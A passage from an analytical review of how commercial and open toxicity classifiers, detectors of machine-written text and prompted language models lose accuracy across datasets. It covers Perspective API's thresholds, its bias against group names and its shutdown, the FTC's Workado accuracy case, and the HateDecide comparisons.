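| Civil Comments | Online comments, 48 words long on average, from a collection that Jigsaw published | 50,000 |
| HateXplain | Short posts from Twitter and Gab, with annotators' reasons for their labels | 14,000 |
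| SBIC (Social Bias Inference Corpus) | Real posts, many of which imply a stereotype without using a slur | 33,000 |
| ToxiGen | Short statements about minority groups, mostly machine-written and without slurs | 7,800 |

They describe all four as balanced, with as many hateful texts as harmless ones, so guessing would be 50% accurate. From Civil Comments and ToxiGen, they kept only texts on which all annotators had agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the borderline cases that a real website must handle.

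Customers could find out little about most of the models. Amazon and Microsoft described theirs only as proprietary. OpenAI gave a date for its model, and Google gave a date and a name, PaLM 2. Google also warned customers about its confidence scores: "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

Jigsaw disclosed the most of the five, describing the type of model, where the training data came from, how well the model performed and what it was for. Some of this appeared in model cards, the one- or two-page summaries proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). That paper used Jigsaw's toxicity model as one of its two examples. Jigsaw was also the only one to give real guidance on choosing a threshold, but it gave no date or version number for the model.

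### Accuracy on each dataset

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92.2% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| Perspective | 87.8% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI | 78.6% | 78.0% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Microsoft | 75.8% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Google | 69.9% | 66.4% | 64.4% | 62.7% |

On a balanced dataset, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of two error rates, the share of harmless texts flagged and the share of hateful texts missed. The published figures for Civil Comments match this formula, and those for SBIC are off by at most 1.5 points. The HateXplain figures are consistent with each other only if about 59% of the posts were hateful. In that case, flagging every post would have been about 59% accurate, not far below Google's 66.4%.

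On ToxiGen, only OpenAI's published figures are inconsistent with each other. Its error rates, 5.6% and 33.2%, would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, lists the error rates as 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't fit either. The published accuracy and F1 both match exactly if OpenAI's service flagged 3.32% of harmless statements and missed 56.0% of hateful ones. The likely explanation is therefore a misplaced decimal point, and the service probably missed more than half of the hateful statements rather than the published third.

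Jigsaw's model cards report an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out data. Perspective's AUC was within that range on Civil Comments, at 0.97, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence or on a threshold, so neither can explain the gap. The other datasets must contain texts that are harder for Perspective to classify, or labels that follow a different rule.

OpenAI's service had a higher AUC than Perspective on three of the four datasets and a lower one on Civil Comments. Perspective probably had an advantage there because Jigsaw, its developer, published that dataset and labelled it for toxicity, which Perspective is meant to detect. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Markov and others in which OpenAI's service also did better than Perspective on every dataset except Jigsaw's.

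Amazon may also have had an advantage on Jigsaw's data. In the 2024 version of the audit, Hartmann and colleagues say Amazon had probably trained its model on that data. Their only evidence is Amazon's high score, but three of the five services scored below 80% on the dataset, so it wasn't easy for all of them. Old public datasets always carry this risk, because anyone can train on them and the auditors can't see who did.

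### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Perspective's result on ToxiGen shows how much accuracy a service can lose through its threshold alone. Its AUC of 0.829 was second to OpenAI's 0.872, so it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well. Yet it was slightly less accurate than Google's service, which had an AUC of only 0.650.

Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A threshold set too high can produce this pattern even when the classifier ranks statements well. For example, if most harmless statements scored around 0.1 and most hateful ones around 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 would separate them well, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss nearly all the hateful ones.

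It is possible to work out a minimum for what the threshold cost. On balanced data, there is always some threshold for which

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUC) / 2)

With an AUC of 0.829, this gives 71%, so Perspective lost at least nine points of accuracy, and probably more, because of its threshold. If the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 75% accuracy on ToxiGen and 91% on Civil Comments. Accuracy would then be about 16 points lower on ToxiGen than on Civil Comments, instead of 26, and that difference would come from a worse ranking.

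Finding the best threshold requires labelled texts, and the choice affects some classifiers more than others. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tried many thresholds on HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 machine-written texts about 34 groups. The F1 of Detoxify, a free toxicity model, hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. Perspective's F1 reached 0.819 at its best threshold but fell steeply on either side. On comments written by people, Perspective's F1 was 0.484, though F1 also depends on the share of comments that are hateful.

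In the companies' defence, Jigsaw advises against full automation, and Perspective was much better at ranking comments for moderators than one would expect from its 61.6% accuracy.

### Group names as misleading cues

Jigsaw's early model did well on its test data, but users found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that named a minority. Fortune (2017) reported the example "I am a gay black woman". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, staff had already checked that the human labels were accurate. When they reviewed the training data again, they found that most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the model had learned to treat the names of groups as signs of toxicity.

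A held-out test doesn't reveal this problem if the test comments come from the same source as the training data. If most comments with the word "gay" are toxic in both sets, a model that flags the word will usually be right. The model starts to fail when people use the word mainly to talk about themselves.

Hartmann and colleagues tested all five services for the same weakness in two ways. The first was a word-swap test, in which they replaced the name of a minority in a sentence with that of a majority group and compared the scores. Only the swapped words differ, so any difference in score has to come from them. For example, "Being Muslim is fun" got an average score of 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. They used 34 pairs of words in 25,738 pairs of very short artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts.

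Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores from every service in every sample. "Gay" had the largest effect, raising scores by an average of 0.24 compared with "straight". Amazon's service also gave clearly higher scores to harmless sentences with words for Muslims and Jews. The effects for women and Black people were small, and most services gave sentences about Latinos lower scores than the same sentences about white people. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely on group names in general, but this test supports their conclusion much more strongly for some groups than for others.

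The differences were smaller in hateful sentences, because their scores were already high and a group's name could add little. The effect of the word "gay" may also not come entirely from prejudice against a group. People use it as an insult, while "straight" has many innocent meanings, as in "a straight answer".

The second test, called SHAP, estimates how much each word contributed to a score. It hides different combinations of words, sends each version to the service, and averages the change in score that each word causes. The researchers ran it only on texts that the services had misclassified, but it still took more than a million queries. Perspective and Microsoft accepted few queries per second, so testing them took two weeks of continuous requests.

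The words that contributed most to services flagging harmless texts included "gay", "muslim", "jews" and "christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were names of groups. In hateful texts that services missed, cheerful words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the score. These lists cover only texts that services got wrong, so they don't show how often the same words led to a correct answer.

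Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. They attributed 27% of Microsoft's false alarms to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. They also concluded that the services had been right in some cases, since 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms were hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses, depending on the service, were harmless.

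Google's service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. It also flagged far too many harmless statements about disabled people. But swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores, which puzzled the researchers.

The way Hartmann and colleagues calculated the scores might explain both findings. Each service returns a score for each of several categories, and they used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant. Their list for Google includes "Religion & belief" and "Health". If those counted, a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability could get a high score because of its topic, and swapping one religion for another would not change the score. They report that the high false positive rate persisted with other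 combinations of categories, though in the 2024 version they could not entirely rule out an error of their own.

Choosing a threshold for its average performance can make the problem with group names worse. Becker and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The problem disappeared when they went back to the results of the study they were replicating, so they attribute it to their own thresholds.

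### Four downloadable detectors on four datasets

The accuracy of downloadable detectors varies in a similar way. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores for four of them. LFTW-RoBERTa was trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions, Cardiff-RoBERTa was trained on 13 hate speech datasets, and Llama Guard 3 is a safety model from Meta. The Davidson dataset contains tweets, and MHS (Measuring Hate Speech) contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

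| Detector (F1) | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.754 | 0.635 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.794 | 0.724 | 0.823 | 0.667 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.827 | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.853 | 0.799 | 0.758 | 0.555 |

Prevalence partly explains the differences within a row, but not those within a column. Of the four detectors, Llama Guard 3 scored highest on HateBenchSet and HateXplain but lowest on MHS. Detoxify scored highest on MHS and lowest on the other three datasets. Somebody who chose a detector by its score on one dataset could easily end up with the worst one for another. The same team also tested OpenAI's moderation service, which had an F1 of 0.843 on HateBenchSet and 0.578 on MHS.

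Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 of 0.908 on the Davidson tweets may be another score raised by overlap with the training data, if those tweets were among the model's 13 training datasets. When the team trained it further on their own machine-written examples, its F1 fell to 0.846 on the Davidson tweets but rose to 0.871 on HateBenchSet, which is also machine-written.

All of these scores are probably higher than the detectors would get in actual use. The team removed posts labeled offensive but not hateful from the datasets that had such a class, which left 5,593 of the 24,783 Davidson tweets. On the random day of Twitter, such posts were the models' main source of false alarms.

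Even tests of the same detector on the same dataset can give different results. Becker and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.58 for Detoxify on MHS, compared with 0.72 here. MHS rates comments on a severity scale, so each team has to decide which scores count as hate, and may also choose a different threshold for the detector.

### Perspective API as a research instrument

Researchers have used Perspective far more than the other services because it was free, fast and available in many languages. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to remove toxic text from their training data. The other 18 critiqued it.

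Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. But the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. "The match is tomorrow, you muppet" is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, so annotators could label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the definition that users read. This mismatch is a labelling shift within the product itself, and a study that uses the scores to measure hate speech or political incivility adds a second one.

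The meaning of the scores is also easy to misread. Jigsaw explains that a score is a probability, so a comment with 0.9 isn't necessarily more toxic than one with 0.7. But it adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 90% of the comments with a score of 0.9 really are toxic in such a dataset. In a collection where the share of toxic comments is π, the share among comments with a score of s would be

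s × π / (s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π))

If one comment in a hundred is toxic, only about 8% of comments with a score of 0.9 would be toxic. Even this figure assumes the scores are accurate probabilities for the balanced dataset, which Hartmann and colleagues dispute.

Other limits are harder for users to notice. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. It also gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English got 0.97.

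Perspective's scores performed poorly in two studies that used them to measure incivility in politics. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with people's ratings of news and judged Perspective inadequate for the purpose. In a 2025 study that the review cites, Gervais and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

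A low share of uncivil tweets might explain that result, but a bad threshold can't. One possible threshold flags every tweet, and its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), where π is now the share of uncivil tweets. The best F1 can't be lower than that, so at most about 20% of the tweets were uncivil. If the share was close to 20%, Perspective was no better than flagging everything. If it was 2%, flagging everything would have scored only 0.04, and Perspective's scores contained a lot of useful information.

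### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which makes sense because slurs and coded language change. But it didn't announce every update, and users couldn't go back to an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) shows the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective had supplied the original toxicity scores, and when the researchers used it to score the same openings again, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%.

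The newer version may have been more accurate, since the older one could have flagged many harmless sentences, but there is no way to tell without human labels. Either way, scores from different years weren't comparable. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, so a model could move up or down without any change in its output.

Retraining also makes trends hard to study. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to measure incivility among politicians in 26 countries. It found a rise that Perspective's scores did not show. The paper attributes the difference to Perspective's retraining and its weakness in languages other than English. That is plausible, but the rise could also come from errors by GPT-4.1, and Perspective's scores can't show which explanation is right.

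### The end of the service

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the reasons: AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw will not help users switch directly to another service.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a study by scoring its posts again, or apply the same measure to new ones. Others will still be able to compare a study's scores with human labels or try a different threshold, but only if the study saved the score of every post and not just whether it was above 0.7.

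To preserve some of the evidence, the 2026 review team published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains each text's identifier and scores but not the text, which users have to get from the original dataset. Some of those texts may disappear, as many of the Waseem and Hovy tweets did. The archive is also a snapshot, so it can't show how earlier versions of Perspective would have scored the texts.

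Switching to another tool changes what a study measures. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared scores for the same tweets and found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's service. Detoxify's makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it may share many of Perspective's errors. The higher correlation therefore isn't evidence that Detoxify is more accurate than OpenAI's service.

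Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise models that researchers can download and keep unchanged. They object that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name users request it by, though Becker and colleagues were able to request a version dated September 2024. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own finding that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Outsiders have much less evidence about the other companies' services, which could be better or worse. The review asks Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the annotation guidelines before the service closes.

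## Detectors of machine-written text: the Workado order and tests on social media posts

In the earlier cases, people had to judge what a post meant or what it revealed about its writer. Whether a person or a language model wrote a text is a matter of fact, and researchers can easily produce labelled examples by asking a language model for text. But those examples come from particular models given particular instructions, and a detector can score almost perfectly on them and still fail on other text. In 2025, a gap of this kind led to a US government order against Workado, which sold a detector of machine-written text.

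### A claim of 98.3% accuracy

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold an "AI Content Detector" to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed that the training data included blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disputed both claims. According to the complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado had neither built nor trained the model, and had not tested it on marketing text. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text, and it was free to download from Hugging Face.

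The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje report 98.2% accuracy for this type of model on other abstracts from the same collection. The students also published tests on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the machine-written texts. The FTC alleges that Workado relied solely on the academic result.

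The FTC's complaint gives the product's accuracy as 74.5% and its detection rate, or recall, as 53.2%. But the agency's press release said that "independent testing" had found an "accuracy rate" of 53%, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. The tests were independent of Workado, but the model's own developers ran them.

The difference matters to anyone who fears a false accusation. If half the non-academic texts were machine-written, and the 53.2% recall and 74.5% accuracy come from the same test, the model classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would have wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, compared with about 3% on research abstracts and 50% for a coin toss. Nearly all the lost accuracy would then come from missed machine text, since recall had been 99.7% on abstracts. The coin-toss comparison is fair for marketers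 who wanted to know whether their machine-written copy would pass as human, and the complaint uses it for that case.

The non-academic texts were probably not inherently harder to classify. The students trained another copy of the same base model on real and machine-written Wikipedia introductions, and it was 99.8% accurate on texts of that kind. If the non-academic test used these introductions, its machine-written text came from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT, so the source had changed as well as the topic. None of the published results covers marketing copy or text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so the product's accuracy for its customers is unknown.

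Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's final order, which took effect in August 2025 and runs for 20 years, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep records of where its test data came from, how many texts were in each class, how it kept training and test data apart, and why the test data suit the expected use. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports.

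The order doesn't fine Workado or stop it from selling the detector. Two advocacy groups asked for mandatory testing by outsiders, but the FTC declined, saying the evidence requirement was enough. The order binds only Workado and creates no general duty to report accuracy.

### The same detectors on different social media posts

The Workado case concerns marketing and web text, and none of its figures come from social media. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for social media in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two language models write imitations. They then trained three classifiers on messages from some of the users and tested them on messages from others, with AUCs between 0.961 and 0.969. On Fox8-23, a set of tweets from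 a real network of bots, the same classifiers had AUCs between 0.714 and 0.722.

They also tested existing detectors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one of these, OSM-Det, for social media in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already*. They trained it on AIGTBench, a collection of public datasets and texts from Medium, Quora and Reddit, and reported an accuracy of 97.9%. Another detector came from MultiSocial, a multilingual dataset of posts and machine-written paraphrases. The table gives AUCs, with each detector's own kind of data in brackets.

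| Detector | AIGTBench | MultiSocial | Reddit and Telegram imitations | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det | (0.999) | 0.675 | 0.603 | 0.620 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.935 | (0.974) | 0.700 | 0.582 |
| Best new classifier on its own data | Not given | Not given | (0.969) | 0.714 |
| Binoculars (no labelled training texts) | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.665 | 0.550 |

Every trained detector did best on its own kind of data. Scores did not always fall much on other data, and the MultiSocial classifier still reached 0.935 on AIGTBench. OSM-Det's score fell partly because its makers trained it only on English.

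Sun and colleagues had already used OSM-Det to estimate how much of each platform was machine-written. It flagged about 37% of Medium articles by late 2024 but only 2.45% of Reddit comments in mid-2024, and they concluded that Reddit users relied less on language models. However, it also wrongly flagged 1.70% of older Reddit comments written by people. The estimate for Reddit depends almost entirely on the proportion of machine-written comments that OSM-Det catches, which nobody has measured on real Reddit comments. The true share would be about 0.8% if it caught all of them and about 9% if it caught only one in ten.

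### What the bot tweets can show

The Fox8-23 tweets are valuable because bots really posted them, but their labels are uncertain. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the network by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's refusals that some bots had posted by accident. Many of the suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, so Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to them. For comparison, they took 1,140 human accounts from older datasets, with tweets from years before ChatGPT. The detectors they tried in 2023 couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart.

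The labels in this dataset belong to accounts and not to single tweets. On average, 38% of a bot's tweets were retweets or quotes, and a person may have written the original. Suppose that a share q of the tweets labelled as machine-written are really by people and get the same scores as other human tweets. Then

measured AUC = (1 − q) × true AUC + q × 0.5

With a true AUC of 0.97 and q at 38%, the measured AUC would be 0.79. It would fall to 0.72 if people had written about 53% of the bots' tweets. Wrong labels could therefore explain much of the fall if the test included retweets and quotes, but probably not all of it.

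When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the posts from each account, the AUC of their best classifier rose to 0.989 on Fox8-23, and OSM-Det's rose from 0.620 to 0.861. With only 20 posts per account, the best classifier reached about 0.97. Averaging helps because a weak signal that appears in every post adds up, while random errors tend to cancel out.

This is good news for platforms, which usually want to find bot accounts rather than single posts. But the 1,140 bots seem to belong to one network, and most promoted cryptocurrency, so they are closer to a single case than to 1,140 independent ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that these bots revealed themselves and date from 2023, so today's bots may be much harder to detect.

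### Why short posts are harder

Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text, so some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is and average the results. These detectors need no labelled training texts. The simplest, called log-likelihood, uses the model's probabilities directly. Binoculars also uses a second model to correct for how predictable the passage should be.

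Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short*, worked out how length affects such averages. They measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One odd word hardly changes an average over 200 tokens, but it can dominate an average over ten. The scores of human texts therefore spread out as the texts get shorter, in proportion to one over the square root of the length. More of them then cross a threshold that somebody chose for long texts:

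false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, z is the number that gives the intended false positive rate at that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts of 200 tokens would flag 5% of those with 100 tokens and 12% of those with 50, roughly the length of a tweet.

Janga and Zhan then tested Binoculars on passages from Wikipedia, news stories and product reviews, alongside machine-written text from two language models. The middle column shows the results for a single threshold, which they chose using 200-token texts with the aim of flagging 5% of human texts. For the last column, they chose a new threshold for each length with the same aim.

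| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, one threshold | Machine texts caught, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds fix the false alarms, but detectors still miss machine-written texts. With texts of ten tokens, Binoculars caught only about twice as many of them as random flagging would have.

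The log-likelihood detector, by contrast, flagged only 1% of ten-token human texts when its threshold was set on 200-token texts. Language models predict the first few words of a text poorly because they have little context, so all short texts look more human. The detector therefore raises few false alarms but misses nearly all the machine text. Someone who moves a detector from articles to tweets can't assume that its errors will be mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

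The amount of text a detector needs also depends on how different machine text is from human text. In Janga and Zhan's formula, the required length grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average human score and the average machine score. If a new language model halves the gap, the detector needs four times as much text. For a detector that scores text by log-likelihood, they estimate that catching 80% of machine texts with a 5% false positive rate would take about 1,100 tokens, far more than most posts contain.

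But length can't be the main reason the classifiers in the previous comparison did so badly on the bot tweets. On data like its training data, the best classifier of Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUC of 0.990 on posts of more than 150 characters and 0.920 on those of fewer than 50. Even 0.920 is far above the 0.714 it reached on Fox8-23. A trained detector can do well on short posts if it has learned the patterns typical of the model that generated them.

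### Text from unfamiliar language models

A trained detector has to infer where a text came from. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that such detectors learn the features of the machine-written texts in their training data rather than those of machine-written language in general. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) tested this by changing the prompt, the language model or the dataset. Detectors with near-perfect accuracy on familiar text were substantially less accurate after these changes.

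Trokhymovych and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they had two language models imitate the same users. The classifier trained on MultiSocial had an AUC of 0.812 on posts by the smaller model and 0.596 on posts by the larger one. The platforms were also the same, so most of the difference must come from the models.

OSM-Det had scored between 92.5% and 99.9% accuracy on text from nine language models that weren't in its training data. But each model had done the same task as before, polishing texts from AIGTBench, so the source texts and instructions were still familiar. Most of the published accuracy and F1 figures are also consistent with a test that contained only machine-written texts. Such a test can show how often a detector misses machine-written text, but not how often it wrongly flags human writing.

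Commercial detectors have this problem too. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a paid service, on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%). But it missed many abstracts that language models had rewritten. The share it labelled fully human ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and depended strongly on the version of the language model. A company could truthfully advertise the false positive rate without mentioning these misses.

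*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found that the accuracy of off-the-shelf detectors on short social media posts depended heavily on which language model had written the posts, and that no detector was reliable for all the models.

### Disaster posts and misleading surface cues

A detector retrained on the new kind of post may only appear to improve. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested OSM-Det on posts about nine disasters. They had a language model write a new post from the facts in each of 3,000 real posts, so that the human and machine posts had the same topics. They also made a lightly proofread copy of each human post, which they still counted as human, and a more emotional version of each machine post.

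OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of the machine-written posts and 37.8% of the human-written ones. Its AUC was 0.521, so its ranking of the posts was close to random. Much of Perspective's error on ToxiGen, by contrast, came from a bad threshold. When Zhou and Zhan used posts about other disasters to help choose a stricter threshold, OSM-Det flagged 10.4% of the machine-written posts and 6.7% of the human-written ones.

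No detector could have got a perfect score on this test, because in 7% of the sets the machine post was identical to the proofread human post, so the same words had both labels. Such matches can happen because there are few ways to report in one sentence that, for example, an earthquake has killed 82 people. The labels also depend on the definition used, since someone who counts any help from a language model as machine writing would label the proofread posts as machine-written.

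Zhou and Zhan next retrained OSM-Det's final layer on posts about other disasters, which raised its AUC to 0.817. To find out what the detector had learned, they built a simpler classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags, links and leftover retweet markers. It distinguished the original human posts from the factual machine ones with an AUC of 0.784. A version of OSM-Det retrained for the same comparison reached 0.733. When the researchers removed most of these cues from the posts and retrained it, its AUC fell to 0.594.

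Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from how the researchers prepared the posts. A bot operator would prepare posts differently, so the retrained detector would probably lose much of its advantage in real use.

### Better detectors, mostly tested on longer texts

Newer detectors do much better on some tests. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another paid service, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts from RAID, a public benchmark. Only 50 of the human texts were Reddit posts, so the true false positive rate on such posts could still be as high as about 6%. Because RAID is an existing benchmark, these results are also little evidence of accuracy on newly collected posts or on text from newer language models.

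The strongest general-purpose language models can now detect machine-written text themselves. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports false positive rates near zero on 9,687 human-written English documents. The newer models are also cheaper than Pangram, with one costing $27 per 1,000 documents compared with Pangram's $376. These results are for full documents, which give a detector far more evidence than a tweet does.

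*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used Pangram on campaign websites, emails and posts on X. It interpreted its estimates for X more cautiously than those for websites and emails because Pangram works best on texts of more than 100 words written in complete sentences, and the X posts averaged only 125 tokens, or somewhat fewer than 100 words.

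## Language models given the definition in a prompt

Most of the classifiers in the earlier cases learned what to flag from labelled examples, so anyone with a different definition of hate had to accept the old one or pay for new labels and retraining. With a general language model, the user can instead write a definition in the prompt, add the post and ask for a label. If labelling shift causes much of the drop in accuracy on new data, stating the right definition should prevent that part of the drop.

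OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a free model that takes a written policy and a text as separate inputs. OpenAI argues that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from examples. But it also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the model.

Large language models are expensive to run on millions of posts, so some companies and hobbyists now offer "decision models". These read instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score, without writing text (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*).

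Putting the definition in a language model's prompt may not be enough to make it accurate on new data. GPT-5.1 had a definition in its prompt when it classified the random day of Twitter data, and its precision was still very low.

### One model, four definitions

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, built a test called HateDecide from four English datasets that define hate differently.

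| Dataset | Texts | What counts as hate | Texts tested | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Written by annotators to fool classifiers | Intentional abuse of marginalised groups; attacks on men, white people or heterosexuals don't count | 4,120 | 55% |
| MHS | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | Prejudiced, hostile language about innate characteristics | 3,203 | 24% |
| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | Hatred or humiliation of a social group | 1,924 | 31% |
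| HateCheck | Short constructed sentences | Abuse aimed at a protected group or its members | 3,728 | 69% |

HateXplain's labelling instructions were never published, so the definition in the table comes from an older dataset whose classes HateXplain adopted.

The researchers tested six decision-model setups, including Jev, a commercial service, and Decider, a small free model. They compared these with CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, and with two general OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, both run with reasoning switched off. They also trained two conventional classifiers on each dataset except HateCheck, which has no training data. One classifier used word and letter counts, and the other was DistilBERT, a small language model.

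| Macro-F1 | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| CoPE | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.936 |
| Decider | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| DistilBERT trained on the same dataset | 0.803 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | – |
| Always giving the commoner label | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

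The conventional classifiers lost up to 54 points on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. DistilBERT trained on MHS, for example, scored 0.273 on HateCheck. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 0.24 there, so DistilBERT probably missed nearly all the hateful sentences. DistilBERT trained on Dynamic did well on HateCheck, scoring 0.845. People wrote the texts in both datasets to test classifiers, so the two may have more in common with each other than with ordinary posts.

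GPT-6 Sol had no collapses like these, but its scores still ranged from 0.682 to 0.976 across the four datasets. When a classifier trained on one dataset does badly on another, the cause may be what it learned from the first. Nobody had fitted Sol to any of the four, so the gaps between its scores point to differences in the posts, in the labels and in how consistently people applied them.

The much smaller share of hateful texts in MHS explains little of the gap between Sol's scores on MHS and HateCheck. With the same error rates as on HateCheck, Sol would have scored at least 0.93 on MHS. Part of the remaining gap must come from the texts themselves, because the HateCheck sentences are short and have clear answers.

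The MHS labels are probably another part of the reason. Sol, Luna, Jev and CoPE all scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on MHS, although they differ a lot elsewhere. Random labelling mistakes can't be the whole reason, because DistilBERT reached at least 0.80 after training on MHS labels. The labels must follow some pattern that a classifier can learn from examples but these four models didn't get from the definition. On Dynamic, by contrast, Sol beat the DistilBERT trained on that dataset by nine points.

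A bad threshold doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Using 200 labelled MHS comments to choose a better threshold for Jev raised its score on a sample of 800 other comments only from 0.668 to 0.678.

Sol still had trouble telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones. On 1,000 HateXplain posts, which could be labelled hateful, offensive or normal, it labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. Its macro-F1 was 0.604, compared with 0.639 for the word-counting classifier, which was trained on 5,000 posts from the dataset.

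### The model may have seen the test

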